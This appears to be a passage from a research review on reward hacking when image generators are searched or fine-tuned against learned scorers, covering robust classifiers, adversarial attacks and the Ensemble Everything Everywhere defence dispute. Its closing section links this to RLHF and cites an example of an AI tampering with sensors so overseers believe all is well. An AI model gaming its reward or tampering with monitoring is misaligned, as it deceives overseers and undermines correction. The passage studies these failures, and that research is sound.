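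The starting noise in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16,384 numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, so its length is close to √16,384 = 128 and typically differs from that by less than 1. Noise consisting only of zeros has the highest probability density, but a random draw will essentially never land near it. Fixing the length, as DOODL does, is not enough to keep the noise typical of a random draw, because noise in which every number is 1 also has a length of exactly 128 and is plainly not random.

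Tang and colleagues therefore also penalize noise whose averages and correlations differ from those of random numbers. They shuffle the numbers repeatedly before checking, so that noise can't pass by looking random in only one arrangement. The penalty slightly slowed the brightness search, but the images matched the prompt much better. When they maximized the aesthetic score, the penalty barely slowed the search and prevented the drop in HPSv2 and PickScore that occurred without it.

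In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that restricting the noise cannot be enough, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image. They report that noise optimization still fails despite Tang and colleagues' penalty. For the prompt "generate an image of a fly", it produced an image that had a high aesthetic score but did not show a fly. Maximizing darkness gave almost completely black images that omitted the white cat in the prompt, and minimizing file size gave a nearly blank image. Optimizing for the reward models' scores led to oversaturated colours and lost detail.

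MIRA penalizes an estimate of how far the images have moved from what the generator would have produced with the original noise. Its developers tested it in three studies with human raters.

| Generator and scorer | Rival method | MIRA's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, aesthetic score | Tang and colleagues | 80.3% |
| SDXL, HPSv2 | Tang and colleagues | 55.8% |
| SDXL-Turbo, HPSv2 | ReNO, another noise optimizer | 63.4% |

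On Stable Diffusion 1.5, people preferred the images with lower aesthetic scores by four to one. That preference nearly disappears in the SDXL study, but it is unclear why, because both the generator and the scorer are different. HPSv2 receives the prompt, which makes it harder to raise the score with images that ignore the prompt.

MIRA also stops at lower scores, so some of its advantage may come from searching less. Zhai and colleagues found that images from ordinary noise optimization drifted further from the generator's usual output with every step. Stopping that search earlier might also have helped, but the human studies did not test this.

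### Picking the best of many samples

A simpler search generates many images and keeps the one with the highest score. In an early test, *GLIDE* had human raters compare its model's images with those from DALL-E, OpenAI's first text-to-image model. At one sampling setting, raters preferred GLIDE's image for caption match 83 percent of the time when DALL-E's image was an ordinary sample, and 71 percent when CLIP had picked it as the best of many. For photorealism the figures were 91 and 89 percent. Selection by CLIP thus made DALL-E's images match their captions better but hardly more realistic, the same pattern as with CLIP guidance.

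Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, tested selection more broadly with FLUX.1-dev. For each of 200 prompts, they used enough computation for about 96 images and kept the best one. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash then graded these images from 0 to 100 on accuracy, visual quality and three other criteria.

| Scorer used for selection | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
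| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIP | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| Average ranking by all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Selecting images by aesthetic score slightly lowered their CLIP score, and selecting by CLIP score slightly lowered their aesthetic score. Ma and colleagues call this *verifier hacking*. But Gemini's grade rose in every case, so by this measure a higher score did mean a better picture. Combining the scorers gave the highest grade, although each score rose less than when it was the only one used for selection.

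On a benchmark of colours, shapes, numbers and spatial relations, however, ImageReward alone beat the combined ranking in all six categories. The aesthetic predictor lowered results in several categories, including texture, which fell from 0.63 to 0.58, and Ma and colleagues suggest that it weakened the combination. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) picked the best of 195 images and likewise found ImageReward among the scorers least prone to hacking on such tasks.

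Selection is milder than gradient search because picking one of n samples can make any kind of image at most n times as common. If a strange pattern appears in one in a billion samples, it will appear in at most about one in ten million selected images when n is 96. Gradient search has no such limit, because it can construct an image that the generator would never have produced by chance.

Picking the highest-scoring image can still favor flaws that are common in the generator's output. Suppose 5 percent of its images are oversaturated and the scorer always ranks those highest. The chance that a batch of 96 contains at least one is 1 − 0.95⁹⁶, or 99.3 percent, so nearly every image picked this way will be oversaturated.

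Selection can also exaggerate a real improvement. Suppose the score is the sum of an image's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 96 images will score about 3.5 points above average, but only half of that gain, about 1.8 points, is better quality. The rest is favourable error.

Zhai and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between selecting the best of 50 samples and optimizing the noise. With GPT-4o as the judge and the aesthetic score as the target, MIRA beat noise optimization 80 percent of the time and the best of 50 samples 62 percent of the time, on prompts that each name one animal. If these preferences follow the Elo formula, the best of 50 would beat noise optimization about 71 percent of the time, even though its aesthetic scores are lower. When the target is darkness, the estimate favors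 noise optimization instead, because few ordinary samples are very dark and the judge was also instructed to count success on the target.

### Fine-tuning the generator

Developers can also change the generator's weights so that all its images score higher. Some methods backpropagate from the scorer into the generator. Others use reinforcement learning, which needs only the scores. In a common version, called GRPO, the generator makes a group of images for one prompt, and each image gets an advantage of

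(its score − the group's mean score) / the group's standard deviation.

Training then makes images with positive advantages more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a group whose scores differ by a thousandth count as much as one whose scores differ widely. So once all the images are good, training can continue on tiny score differences that may have nothing to do with quality.

In the most severe failures, the generator ignores the prompt. *PRDP* (2024) trained Stable Diffusion on prompts naming 45 animals, with the aesthetic predictor as the scorer. With DDPO, an earlier reinforcement learning method, the model ended up producing similar images for every animal. This scorer never receives the prompt, so ignoring it did not lower the score. Selection could not have caused a failure this severe, because it leaves the generator unchanged.

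Scorers that receive the prompt lead to other failures. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the non-diffusion generator Janus-Pro against several scorers. Training on HPSv2 gave vivid, oversaturated pictures, and the measurements from that run began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Training on an object detector gave simple scenes centred on the requested objects. Each trained model scored higher on its own scorer and related ones, but usually lower on scorers that measure something else. Under every scorer, the images also contained duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and merged bodies, such as a person with a bear's head.

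To see why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, one with such errors and one without. HPSv2 gave the error-free image the higher score in 53 percent of pairs, barely better than guessing. The aesthetic predictor did so in 42 percent, and ImageReward, the best existing scorer, in 68 percent, counting ties as half. A generator can therefore produce these errors with little or no drop in its score.

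*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked people to compare images from Stable Diffusion 3 before and after reinforcement learning on PickScore. They found the trained model's images more attractive but lower in quality. Training instead on how accurately the images reproduce written text improved the match with the prompt but made the images less attractive.

The strength of the search also matters. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods until each reached an aesthetic score of about 6, then compared them on other scorers. This is fairer than comparing them after equal training, since a slow method may look safe only because it has not raised the score much. The paper's own method showed little sign of over-optimization below a score of 7 and some decline later in training. In Tang and colleagues' table, selection stays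 below 7, while noise optimization and gradient-based fine-tuning go well above 8. The threshold of 7 comes from one training method, so it is only a rough guide to the others.

### Remedies during training

The most common remedy is a KL penalty, which lowers the objective as the generator's output moves away from the original model's. *PRDP* includes such a penalty and kept the animals matched to their prompts. But *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that the penalty mainly slows training, and that runs with and without it failed in similar ways once they reached similar scores. Both results make sense if the penalty helps mostly by keeping the score below the level where these failures appear.

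Another remedy is to train on several scorers at once. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* did this after training on a scorer that only checks for the right objects produced simplified scenes with missing backgrounds. *Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models* (2025) added the CLIP score to a version of HPSv2 for a similar reason. But combining scorers does not help with a flaw that none of them detects. When Hong and colleagues trained on HPSv2 and the object detector together, the results were more stable, but the duplicated and distorted objects remained.

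They therefore built an additional scorer for this flaw, ArtifactReward, which prompts a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, to check whether an image contains unrealistic errors. An automatic procedure refined the prompt using about 200 labelled images. ArtifactReward picked the flawless image in 80 percent of the pairs. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings of the larger version of Janus-Pro after training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

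| Scorers used in training | Match with prompt | Realism | Looks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPSv2 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| HPSv2 and object detector | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPSv2, object detector and ArtifactReward | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Training with HPSv2 alone improved the pictures' looks but reduced their realism. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism well above the original level but lost part of the gain in looks. With the smaller version of Janus-Pro, HPSv2 alone improved all three ratings, perhaps because a weaker generator has more room for real improvement. ArtifactReward is also a frozen scorer, so longer training might raise its score without improving the pictures.

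Mao and colleagues instead update the scorer during training. They noticed that existing reward models often give low scores to high-quality images. When the generator's images score higher on average than a set of reference images, they take this as a warning and train the scorer to tell the two sets apart. In 70 percent of comparisons, people preferred the resulting images to those from a generator trained on a frozen PickScore. In another version, the scorer is a small classifier that uses DINOv2's image features and also learns to separate generated images from reference images. In 72.4 percent of comparisons, people found this version's images more attractive than the original model's. The reference images came from another generator, Qwen-Image, so some of the improvement may come from imitating that model.

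*Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) also demonstrates training on live human feedback, which removes the frozen scorer but requires people to rate images throughout training. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) suggests a less labor-intensive option. Images found by search can act as adversarial examples against a scorer, and developers could use them to train a more robust one.

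## Does an adversarially trained scorer withstand the search?

An adversarially trained scorer withstands small changes far better than an ordinary one, and a long search against it usually adds recognizable features of the target instead of static. But its accuracy falls quickly when the changes are larger than those used in training. Recognizable pictures are weak evidence of robustness, since a better attack eliminated most of the claimed robustness of one defence that produced them.

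### Training on the worst small change

Ordinary training lowers a model's average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst small change to each image:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ].

Here θ is the model's weights, y is the correct label of image x, and Δ is the set of allowed changes, usually every change up to some size ε. The *L∞* size of a change is the largest change to any pixel value. Its *L2* size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

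Training alternates between the two parts of the formula:

1. Hold the weights fixed. For each image in the batch, take several gradient steps that raise the loss, and after each step bring the total change back within the limit.
2. Hold the altered images fixed, and update the weights to lower the loss on them.

With seven gradient steps per image, this takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

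A linear scorer shows what a model gains from adversarial training. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the margin be y(w·x), which is positive when the scorer is right. If every pixel value can change by up to ε, the worst change lowers the margin by ε·Σ|wᵢ|. Unlike ordinary training, adversarial training subtracts this amount from every margin, which penalizes large weights. In the earlier example with 150,528 random weights, changing every pixel value by one level could lower the margin by 1.52, or six standard deviations of the score.

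*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple example to show how adversarial training changes the features a model relies on. One feature, x₁, equals the label y, which is +1 or −1, 95 percent of the time. Many other features are only weakly related to the label. If there are 10,000 of these, each independent and normally distributed with mean 0.04y and standard deviation 1, their average has mean 0.04y and standard deviation 0.01. The sign of that average therefore gives the right label more than 99.99 percent of the time.

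An adversary who can move every feature by 0.08 can shift the average to −0.04y, which makes a classifier that relies on the average almost always wrong. The same change barely affects x₁, which would have to move by 2 to switch sides. A weight of v on a faint feature adds 0.04v to the average margin but lets the adversary subtract 0.08v, so adversarial training removes the weight. Tsipras and colleagues prove that the resulting linear classifier relies on x₁ and is right 95 percent of the time, with or without the attack.

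Adversarial training also changes the classifier's gradient. Instead of being spread over thousands of features that are each almost uninformative about the class, it points along x₁, the one feature that visibly differs between the classes. In a photograph, x₁ might correspond to the shape of an ear, and the other features to fine textures.

The example also shows a tradeoff between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. Any classifier that is wrong on a share d of the unaltered data can be right on at most 19d of the attacked data, so one with 99 percent ordinary accuracy can be right at most 19 percent of the time under attack. A classifier for these data can reach 95 percent on both, but raising ordinary accuracy further lowers the limit on accuracy under attack. The tradeoff may be weaker for real photographs, since people recognize objects accurately and small changes rarely fool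 them, but Tsipras and colleagues point out that models beat people on some benchmarks and may do so by using brittle features.

### Pictures from a single robust classifier

Tsipras and colleagues also found that the input gradients of robust models look to people like features of the target class, a property later work named *perceptually aligned gradients*. These gradients followed edges and other visible parts of the object, while those of ordinary models looked like noise.

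They then ran much longer searches than the training had covered. A classifier for a few broad ImageNet classes had trained on changes with an L2 norm of up to 1, and the search could make changes of up to 40. The altered photographs often looked like the new class when the search used the robust model, but looked like noisy copies of the originals when it used an ordinary one.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) turned this into an image generator in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with L2 changes of up to 3. To generate a picture, they drew a blurry starting image from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of the target class, then took 60 gradient steps towards that class, staying within an L2 distance of 40 of the starting image. Spread evenly over a 224×224 image, a change of size 3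 shifts each colour value by about 2 out of 255, and a change of size 40 shifts it by about 26.

The search used no smoothness penalty, augmentation or generator, and many of the pictures are clearly recognizable. But the starting image acts as a prior, because it already has the typical colours and rough layout of the class.

| ImageNet images | Inception score | FID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real photographs | 331.9 | – |
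| Robust classifier | 259.0 | 36.0 |
| BigGAN | 233.1 | 7.4 |

The robust classifier's images have a higher Inception score than BigGAN's but a far worse FID. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the Inception network may label these images too confidently, because they are in effect adversarial examples, which often carry over to other classifiers. On CIFAR-10, however, the robust classifier's Inception score was only 7.5, against 9.2 for BigGAN.

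The same search can fill in missing parts of a photograph, sharpen small images and turn sketches into more realistic pictures. But it failed to turn zebras into horses when it used a horse-versus-zebra classifier trained to be robust to L∞ changes, apparently because the classifier had associated "horse" with blue sky. Adversarial training discourages features that a small change can erase, but a blue sky survives small changes, so the model can still rely on it.

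### Why the gradients resemble the target

The linear example explains why a robust model drops faint features, but not why the remaining features should look like an object. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, propose an explanation based on the *data manifold*, the small, curved region that natural images occupy in the space of all images. From any photograph, some directions lead to other plausible photographs, and the rest lead off the manifold, towards images such as static.

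Split the gradient of a score into a part along the manifold, g_on, and a part pointing off it, g_off. A small random change u alters the score by about u·g, so if the noise has variance σ², the average squared change in the score is σ²‖g‖². Counting only the off-manifold part of the noise gives σ²‖g_off‖². The share of the model's sensitivity that lies off the manifold is therefore

‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖².

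This is also the share of the gradient that points off the manifold. If a model's output changes little under small off-manifold noise, its gradients must mostly point towards other natural images.

Robustness training removes a model's off-manifold sensitivity first, although it does not explicitly distinguish between on-manifold and off-manifold directions. Srinivas and colleagues consider a penalty on the size of the gradient, λ‖g‖², which splits into λ‖g_on‖² + λ‖g_off‖². Because the training images all lie on the manifold, the model needs some sensitivity along it to tell the classes apart, but can lose its off-manifold sensitivity without classifying any training image worse.

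For a linear scorer, a penalty on the weights completely removes any weight pattern that is absent from the training images, including the leftover random weights that a search could otherwise exploit.

The explanation also predicts that, beyond some point, a stronger penalty will reduce the sensitivity that the model needs. To test this, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with several robustness methods at increasing strengths. They used an autoencoder to estimate which directions lie along the manifold, and compared each classifier's gradients with those of a diffusion model.

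With little or no robustness training, the classifiers were more sensitive to noise off the manifold than along it. As the training became stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell while sensitivity along the manifold stayed about the same, and the gradients came to resemble the diffusion model's. Beyond a certain strength, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients became less like the diffusion model's. The resemblance rose and fell in the same way on a smaller version of ImageNet.

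So the most robust model is not necessarily the best one to search against. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved robust training must have this effect on deep networks, and that the diffusion model's gradient is only a stand-in for that of an ideal classifier.

### Robust CLIP models

Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, applied adversarial training to CLIP. For each image and its caption, they found the small change to the image that most reduced the similarity between the two, then trained the image encoder to raise the similarity again, keeping the text encoder fixed. They limited each change to an L2 norm of 1.5, or about one intensity level per pixel value. They kept the limit small because they wanted better gradients more than robustness and feared that stronger training would erase what CLIP had learned.

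To test the result, they ran CLIPDraw's search over brush strokes for 100 captions, using both ordinary CLIP and the robust version. Two other CLIP models then picked the best caption for each drawing from all 100, so guessing would be right 1 percent of the time.

| Scorer in the search | Augmentation | Correct, ConvNeXt judge | Correct, ViT-H judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary CLIP | No | 2% | 1% |
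| Robust CLIP | No | 19% | 32% |
| Ordinary CLIP | Yes | 31% | 70% |
| Robust CLIP | Yes | 52% | 72% |

Without augmentation, the drawings made with ordinary CLIP were no easier to match than random ones. Adversarial training helped a great deal, but augmentation alone helped more. Using both gave the best results, although for the ViT-H judge the robust model added only two percentage points. Human ratings would be more convincing, because both judges are CLIP models without adversarial training, and the *GLIDE* results show that a related model can miss errors that CLIP models share.

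Ganz and Elad also optimized pixels directly with the robust model, still using augmentation and starting from a low-resolution image chosen to fit the caption. On 30,000 MS COCO captions, the pictures had a CLIP score of 34.7, higher than the 33.2 for CogView, a generator with 4 billion parameters. Their FID was worse, at 42.3 against 27.1 for CogView and 12.2 for GLIDE. Ganz and Elad suggest that the FID is high because the model favours colourful, artistic images over ordinary photographs. This gap between the two measures is weaker evidence of a problem than noisy pictures would be, but the search again raised the CLIP score more than realism.

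Robust CLIP models also judge similarity between images better. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* compares two ways of fine-tuning the image encoder on ImageNet photographs with L∞ changes of up to 4/255. One, called TeCoA, trains the encoder to match each altered photograph to its class name. The other, FARE, uses no labels and minimizes

max over δ of ‖f₀(x) − f(x + δ)‖²,

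where f₀ is the original encoder and f is the new one. FARE thus keeps the encoding of every altered image close to the original encoding of the clean image, which lets the new encoder replace the old one in existing systems.

In the main test, NIGHTS, people chose which of two images was more similar to a third. An ordinary CLIP model with a ConvNeXt encoder matched their choices 87.2 percent of the time, and a version adversarially trained with TeCoA matched them 92.3 percent of the time. When an attack changed the third image by up to 4/255, accuracy fell to 0.0 percent for the ordinary model and 81.9 percent for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training improved accuracy even without an attack, which it does not do in most classification tasks. The paper suggests that the training suppresses features that people do not use when they compare images.

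The protection depends on the task. On BAPPS, a similar test with small, distorted image patches, the same robust model was right 74.1 percent of the time without an attack but 26.8 percent with one, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The robust models also lost accuracy on ImageNet and on 13 other classification tasks.

The same paper used gradient ascent, starting from a grey image, to match the encoding of a photograph. The result was noise with ordinary CLIP and a recognizable version of the photograph's content with a FARE model. Only the encoder changed between the two runs, so the comparison is direct.

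### Guiding a diffusion model with a robust classifier

A noise-aware classifier has already trained on images with random noise, so adversarial training has less left to improve. Kawar and colleagues tested whether adversarial training still helps. They added random noise to each ImageNet photograph, searched for a further change of L2 norm at most 0.5 that fooled the classifier, and trained the classifier on the result. They stopped each search as soon as it succeeded, because the full attack on very noisy images would have overwhelmed the classifier early in training.

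They used the classifier to guide the diffusion model of Dhariwal and Nichol at 128×128 pixels and compared it with the original noise-aware classifier.

| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary noise-aware classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust noise-aware classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Most of the improvement in FID comes from having guidance at all. The robust classifier improves it slightly more and makes the images more realistic but less varied. Raising the guidance scale also increases precision and reduces recall, and the robust classifier ran at a scale of 1 while the ordinary one ran at 0.5, so part of the difference may come from stronger guidance. But each scale was the best of several tried for that classifier. In theory, a scale of 1 is right when the gradients are exact, so the robust classifier's doing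 best at 1 is mild evidence that its gradients are more accurate.

Kawar and colleagues then showed people 200 pairs of images, each pair made from the same random noise, and asked which image was more realistic and closer to the class name. In 61.5 percent of pairs, most raters who chose a side preferred the robust classifier's image, and in 31.5 percent most preferred the ordinary classifier's. Counting by pair overstates the preference, because raters chose the robust classifier's image in 40.4 percent of the 5,018 individual answers, chose the ordinary classifier's in 32.4 percent, and saw no difference in the rest.

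### Do aligned gradients make a model robust?

Robust training produces aligned gradients, but this does not show that aligned gradients produce robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse direction by training for aligned gradients without any adversarial images. For every training image and every class c, they added the penalty

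1 − cos(∇S(c), g(c)),

where ∇S(c) is the gradient of the class score and g(c) is a direction that should make the image look more like class c. The simplest choice for g(c) points from the image to the average photograph of the class. The best one came from a diffusion model, as the difference between its gradients with and without the class label. Classifier-free guidance uses the same difference.

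The robustness figures come from AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-18 misclassified every attacked image. The classifier trained with gradients from the diffusion model was right on 55.4 percent of images under L2 changes of up to 0.5, and on 24.0 percent under L∞ changes of up to 8/255. With class averages, the figures were 47.3 and 11.2 percent. A heavier penalty made the changes look better and the classifier more robust.

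This is good evidence that aligning the gradients at every training image makes a model more robust, but it doesn't follow that every model that yields recognizable pictures is robust.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a hypothesis close to that stronger claim, that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. Their defence classifies each image at four resolutions at once, after adding random noise, small shifts and changes of contrast and colour. It also trains a separate classifier on the features of each of many layers, because an attack that fools the last layer often leaves the classifiers on earlier layers mostly correct.

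A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, does the same for each class across the layers, and then uses the third-highest result for each class. One very confident layer therefore can't determine the outcome alone.

Searches against this model produced recognizable images. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that, without adversarial training, it correctly classified about 72 percent of CIFAR-10 images and 48 percent of CIFAR-100 images under AutoAttack with L∞ changes of up to 8/255. Light adversarial training raised the figures to 78 and 51 percent.

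In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) suspected *gradient masking*, in which nearby adversarial examples exist but the gradient does not lead to them. To test this, they rebuilt the model's last layer to guarantee that every image had an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one only 60 percent of the time. They also plotted the loss and saw sharp spikes, which mostly disappeared when they held the model's random choices fixed.

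They then built a stronger attack from known techniques and tested it on 100 images per dataset. The models came from the defence's public code and were not adversarially trained. Each row after plain gradient steps adds something to the previous row.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| 500 plain gradient steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
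| Search against a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the model's random choices | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax during the search. The changes found against the copy without CrossMax also fooled the full model, so CrossMax had mostly been preventing the gradient search from finding adversarial examples that were still there.

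An earlier version of this evaluation, by Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr, reported accuracy near zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes the error behind that figure. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round could change the previous round's output by up to 8/255, when the limit should have applied to the total change from the original image. The total change could therefore reach 160/255, which is plainly visible. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake, and the figures in the table come from the corrected attack.

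Fort also attacked a larger version of the defence within the proper limit and measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20 percent on CIFAR-100. Both this result and the corrected figure of about 14 percent are far below 48 percent. The two results are compatible, because the models differ and a stronger attack might lower Fort's number.

Fort objects to how the benchmark counts failures. An attack within the limit changed the model's answer for one image from "house" to "road" and for another from "sea" to "mountain". When a lecture audience was asked to classify these images from a short list, most people gave the same wrong answers as the model. These cases show that a change of 8/255 can sometimes alter what people see in a small, blurry image, so not every successful attack reveals a flaw in the model, but the evidence comes from only two images. Zhang and colleagues found that only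 some of their own successful changes looked meaningful.

The defence's design may explain how it can produce good pictures without being very robust. It shifts the image, adds noise and combines several resolutions before scoring, so a long search against it gets the benefit of augmentation. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also obtained recognizable pictures from ordinary CLIP models, which have practically no resistance to small attacks, by searching over layers at several resolutions. Direct Ascent Synthesis later developed this approach. Recognizable pictures can therefore come from how the search changes the image, even when a small, carefully chosen change would still fool the model.

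### Accuracy within and beyond the trained size

Ganz and colleagues attacked the same CIFAR-10 classifiers with perturbations of the sizes used in adversarial training and of twice those sizes. The table gives the percentage of images that each ResNet-18 still classified correctly.

| Training | No attack | L2 0.5 | L2 1 | L∞ 8/255 | L∞ 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
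| Adversarial, L2 up to 0.5 | 86.8 | 60.8 | 18.8 | 19.6 | 0.5 |
| Adversarial, L∞ up to 8/255 | 82.5 | 56.6 | 25.3 | 37.6 | 8.0 |
| Aligned gradients only | 78.6 | 55.4 | 30.4 | 24.0 | 1.9 |

Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 7 to 11 percentage points and still left many images vulnerable to changes of the size used in training. Doubling that size cut accuracy by more than two thirds. A different kind of change can be just as damaging. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 changes it by 1.74 in L2 size, more than three times the size used to train the L2 model.

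The model with aligned gradients did best against the larger L2 changes, perhaps because its training was not tied to one size of attack. Ganz and colleagues point out that training on larger changes would also help against them, but would further reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

Larger networks and better training methods improve on these ResNet-18s' results. According to Fort and Lakshminarayanan, the best existing models in 2024 correctly classified about 73 percent of CIFAR-10 images and a little over 40 percent of CIFAR-100 images under L∞ changes of up to 8/255. On ImageNet, adversarial training can severely reduce accuracy on unaltered photographs. The robust ResNet-50 that Santurkar and colleagues used as a generator labelled 45 percent of them correctly, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 76 percent.

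Robustness sometimes extends to changes larger than those used in training. The FARE model was trained on changes of up to 4/255. In a test of detecting unsafe images by comparing them with labelled examples, changes of up to 8/255 reduced its detection rate from 92.2 to 75.0 percent, while ordinary CLIP's fell from 91.6 to 4.2 percent. But with large enough changes, the robust CLIP models' accuracy on similarity judgments also fell to zero.

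A search that starts from a blank image changes it much more than any of these attacks change theirs. If the pixel values of a 224×224 photograph have a standard deviation of 0.25, the photograph lies at an L2 distance of about 97 from a plain grey image of the same brightness. That is more than 30 times the largest change used to train Santurkar and colleagues' classifier. Adversarial training does not cover such distances, so it does not guarantee that the highest-scoring image there will show the target.

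## What does this imply for AI systems trained against learned judges?

An AI system trained against a learned judge can produce outputs that the judge rates highly but people would not. The image experiments show that a search can exploit a scorer even if it works well on ordinary inputs. How likely the same failure is in other AI systems depends mostly on how strongly training optimizes for a high score and whether people correct the judge's mistakes before the system exploits them.

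### The argument

The usual example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training changes the chatbot to raise the predicted ratings. The reward model is the scorer, and the chatbot's answers take the place of the images. AI safety writers reason from the images to such systems roughly as follows:

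1. A learned judge is accurate on inputs like those it trained on.
2. Its scores for other inputs can be badly wrong, and some bad inputs score higher than any good one.
3. A strong enough search for high scores finds such inputs if it can reach them.
4. Training an AI system to maximize the judge's score is a strong search, and it can reach such inputs.
5. The trained system will therefore tend to produce outputs that the judge overrates.

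Statements 1 to 3 hold for many image scorers. CLIP usually matches photographs to the right captions, but gradient ascent found a noise-like image that CLIP scored higher on each of ten artworks' titles than the artwork itself. Statement 4 is about how developers train AI systems, so experiments on images can't settle it.

If a reward model gives too much credit for a confident tone, the equivalent of a noise image for a chatbot trained against it could be a fluent, confident answer that is wrong. The argument therefore doesn't predict that the chatbot will write gibberish.

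### Generated faces

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) also uses image generators to argue the other side. The paper looks for gaps in the case that AI threatens human survival (an existential risk, or x-risk). It challenges Eliezer Yudkowsky's older argument that human values are fragile. He argued that if an AI system's goals left out a single component of those values, such as boredom, the future it prefers might be one perfect moment repeated forever.

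Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks wrong. Yet networks trained on photographs of faces do not leave out noses. Nearly all the portraits on a website of generated faces look normal, although Grace once saw one made of neon green goo. Someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, as a child drawing a face from memory forgets the nose. A system that learned Grace's values from data as well as networks learn faces might carry them out better than Grace does.

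Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answer that a face generator only draws samples from a distribution it has seen. A system meant to outperform people has no examples of the performance it should reach. The obvious way to reach it is to optimize against a judge, but this fails with faces, because the image that gets the highest score from a face discriminator (a network that tells real faces from generated ones) is not a face.

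They also distinguish two kinds of small error. Let U(s) be the true value of an outcome s and V(s) the judge's score, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If s′ has the highest score and s* has the highest true value, then

U(s′) ≥ V(s′) − ε ≥ V(s*) − ε ≥ U(s*) − 2ε.

The highest-scoring outcome is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one, however hard the search. But this holds only if the error is limited for every outcome, and a low average error is a much weaker guarantee. Suppose a judge is off by 0.1 on 999,999 answers out of a million and gives a score of 100 to the last, which is worthless. Its average error rises only from 0.1 to 0.1001. A test on 1,000 random answers would miss the flaw 99.9 percent of the time, but a search through all million would pick the worthless answer.

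Jenner and Treutlein expect errors of this second kind. In their main example, an AI system tampers with the sensors that people rely on, so that everything looks fine when it is not. A reward model could score almost every ordinary situation correctly and still reward this tampering.

Grace's example of face generators is good evidence that networks can learn a complicated concept without missing essential parts. We can't infer much from it about which input a scorer rates highest, because generators don't work by maximizing a face score. Jenner and Treutlein are right about that difference, but it also limits their reply. An AI system that imitates good examples resembles the face generator, so their reply applies to it only if developers then optimize it for higher scores. Developers usually train chatbots first to imitate human text and then to get high ratings.

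People are also better at judging faces than plans. They recognize faces almost perfectly, so anyone can see that a noise image is not a face. But people often misjudge plans, and a judge trained on their ratings will learn some of their mistakes. If a search exploits those mistakes, the people checking the result may also approve of it.

### Aiming at the rating or at the goal

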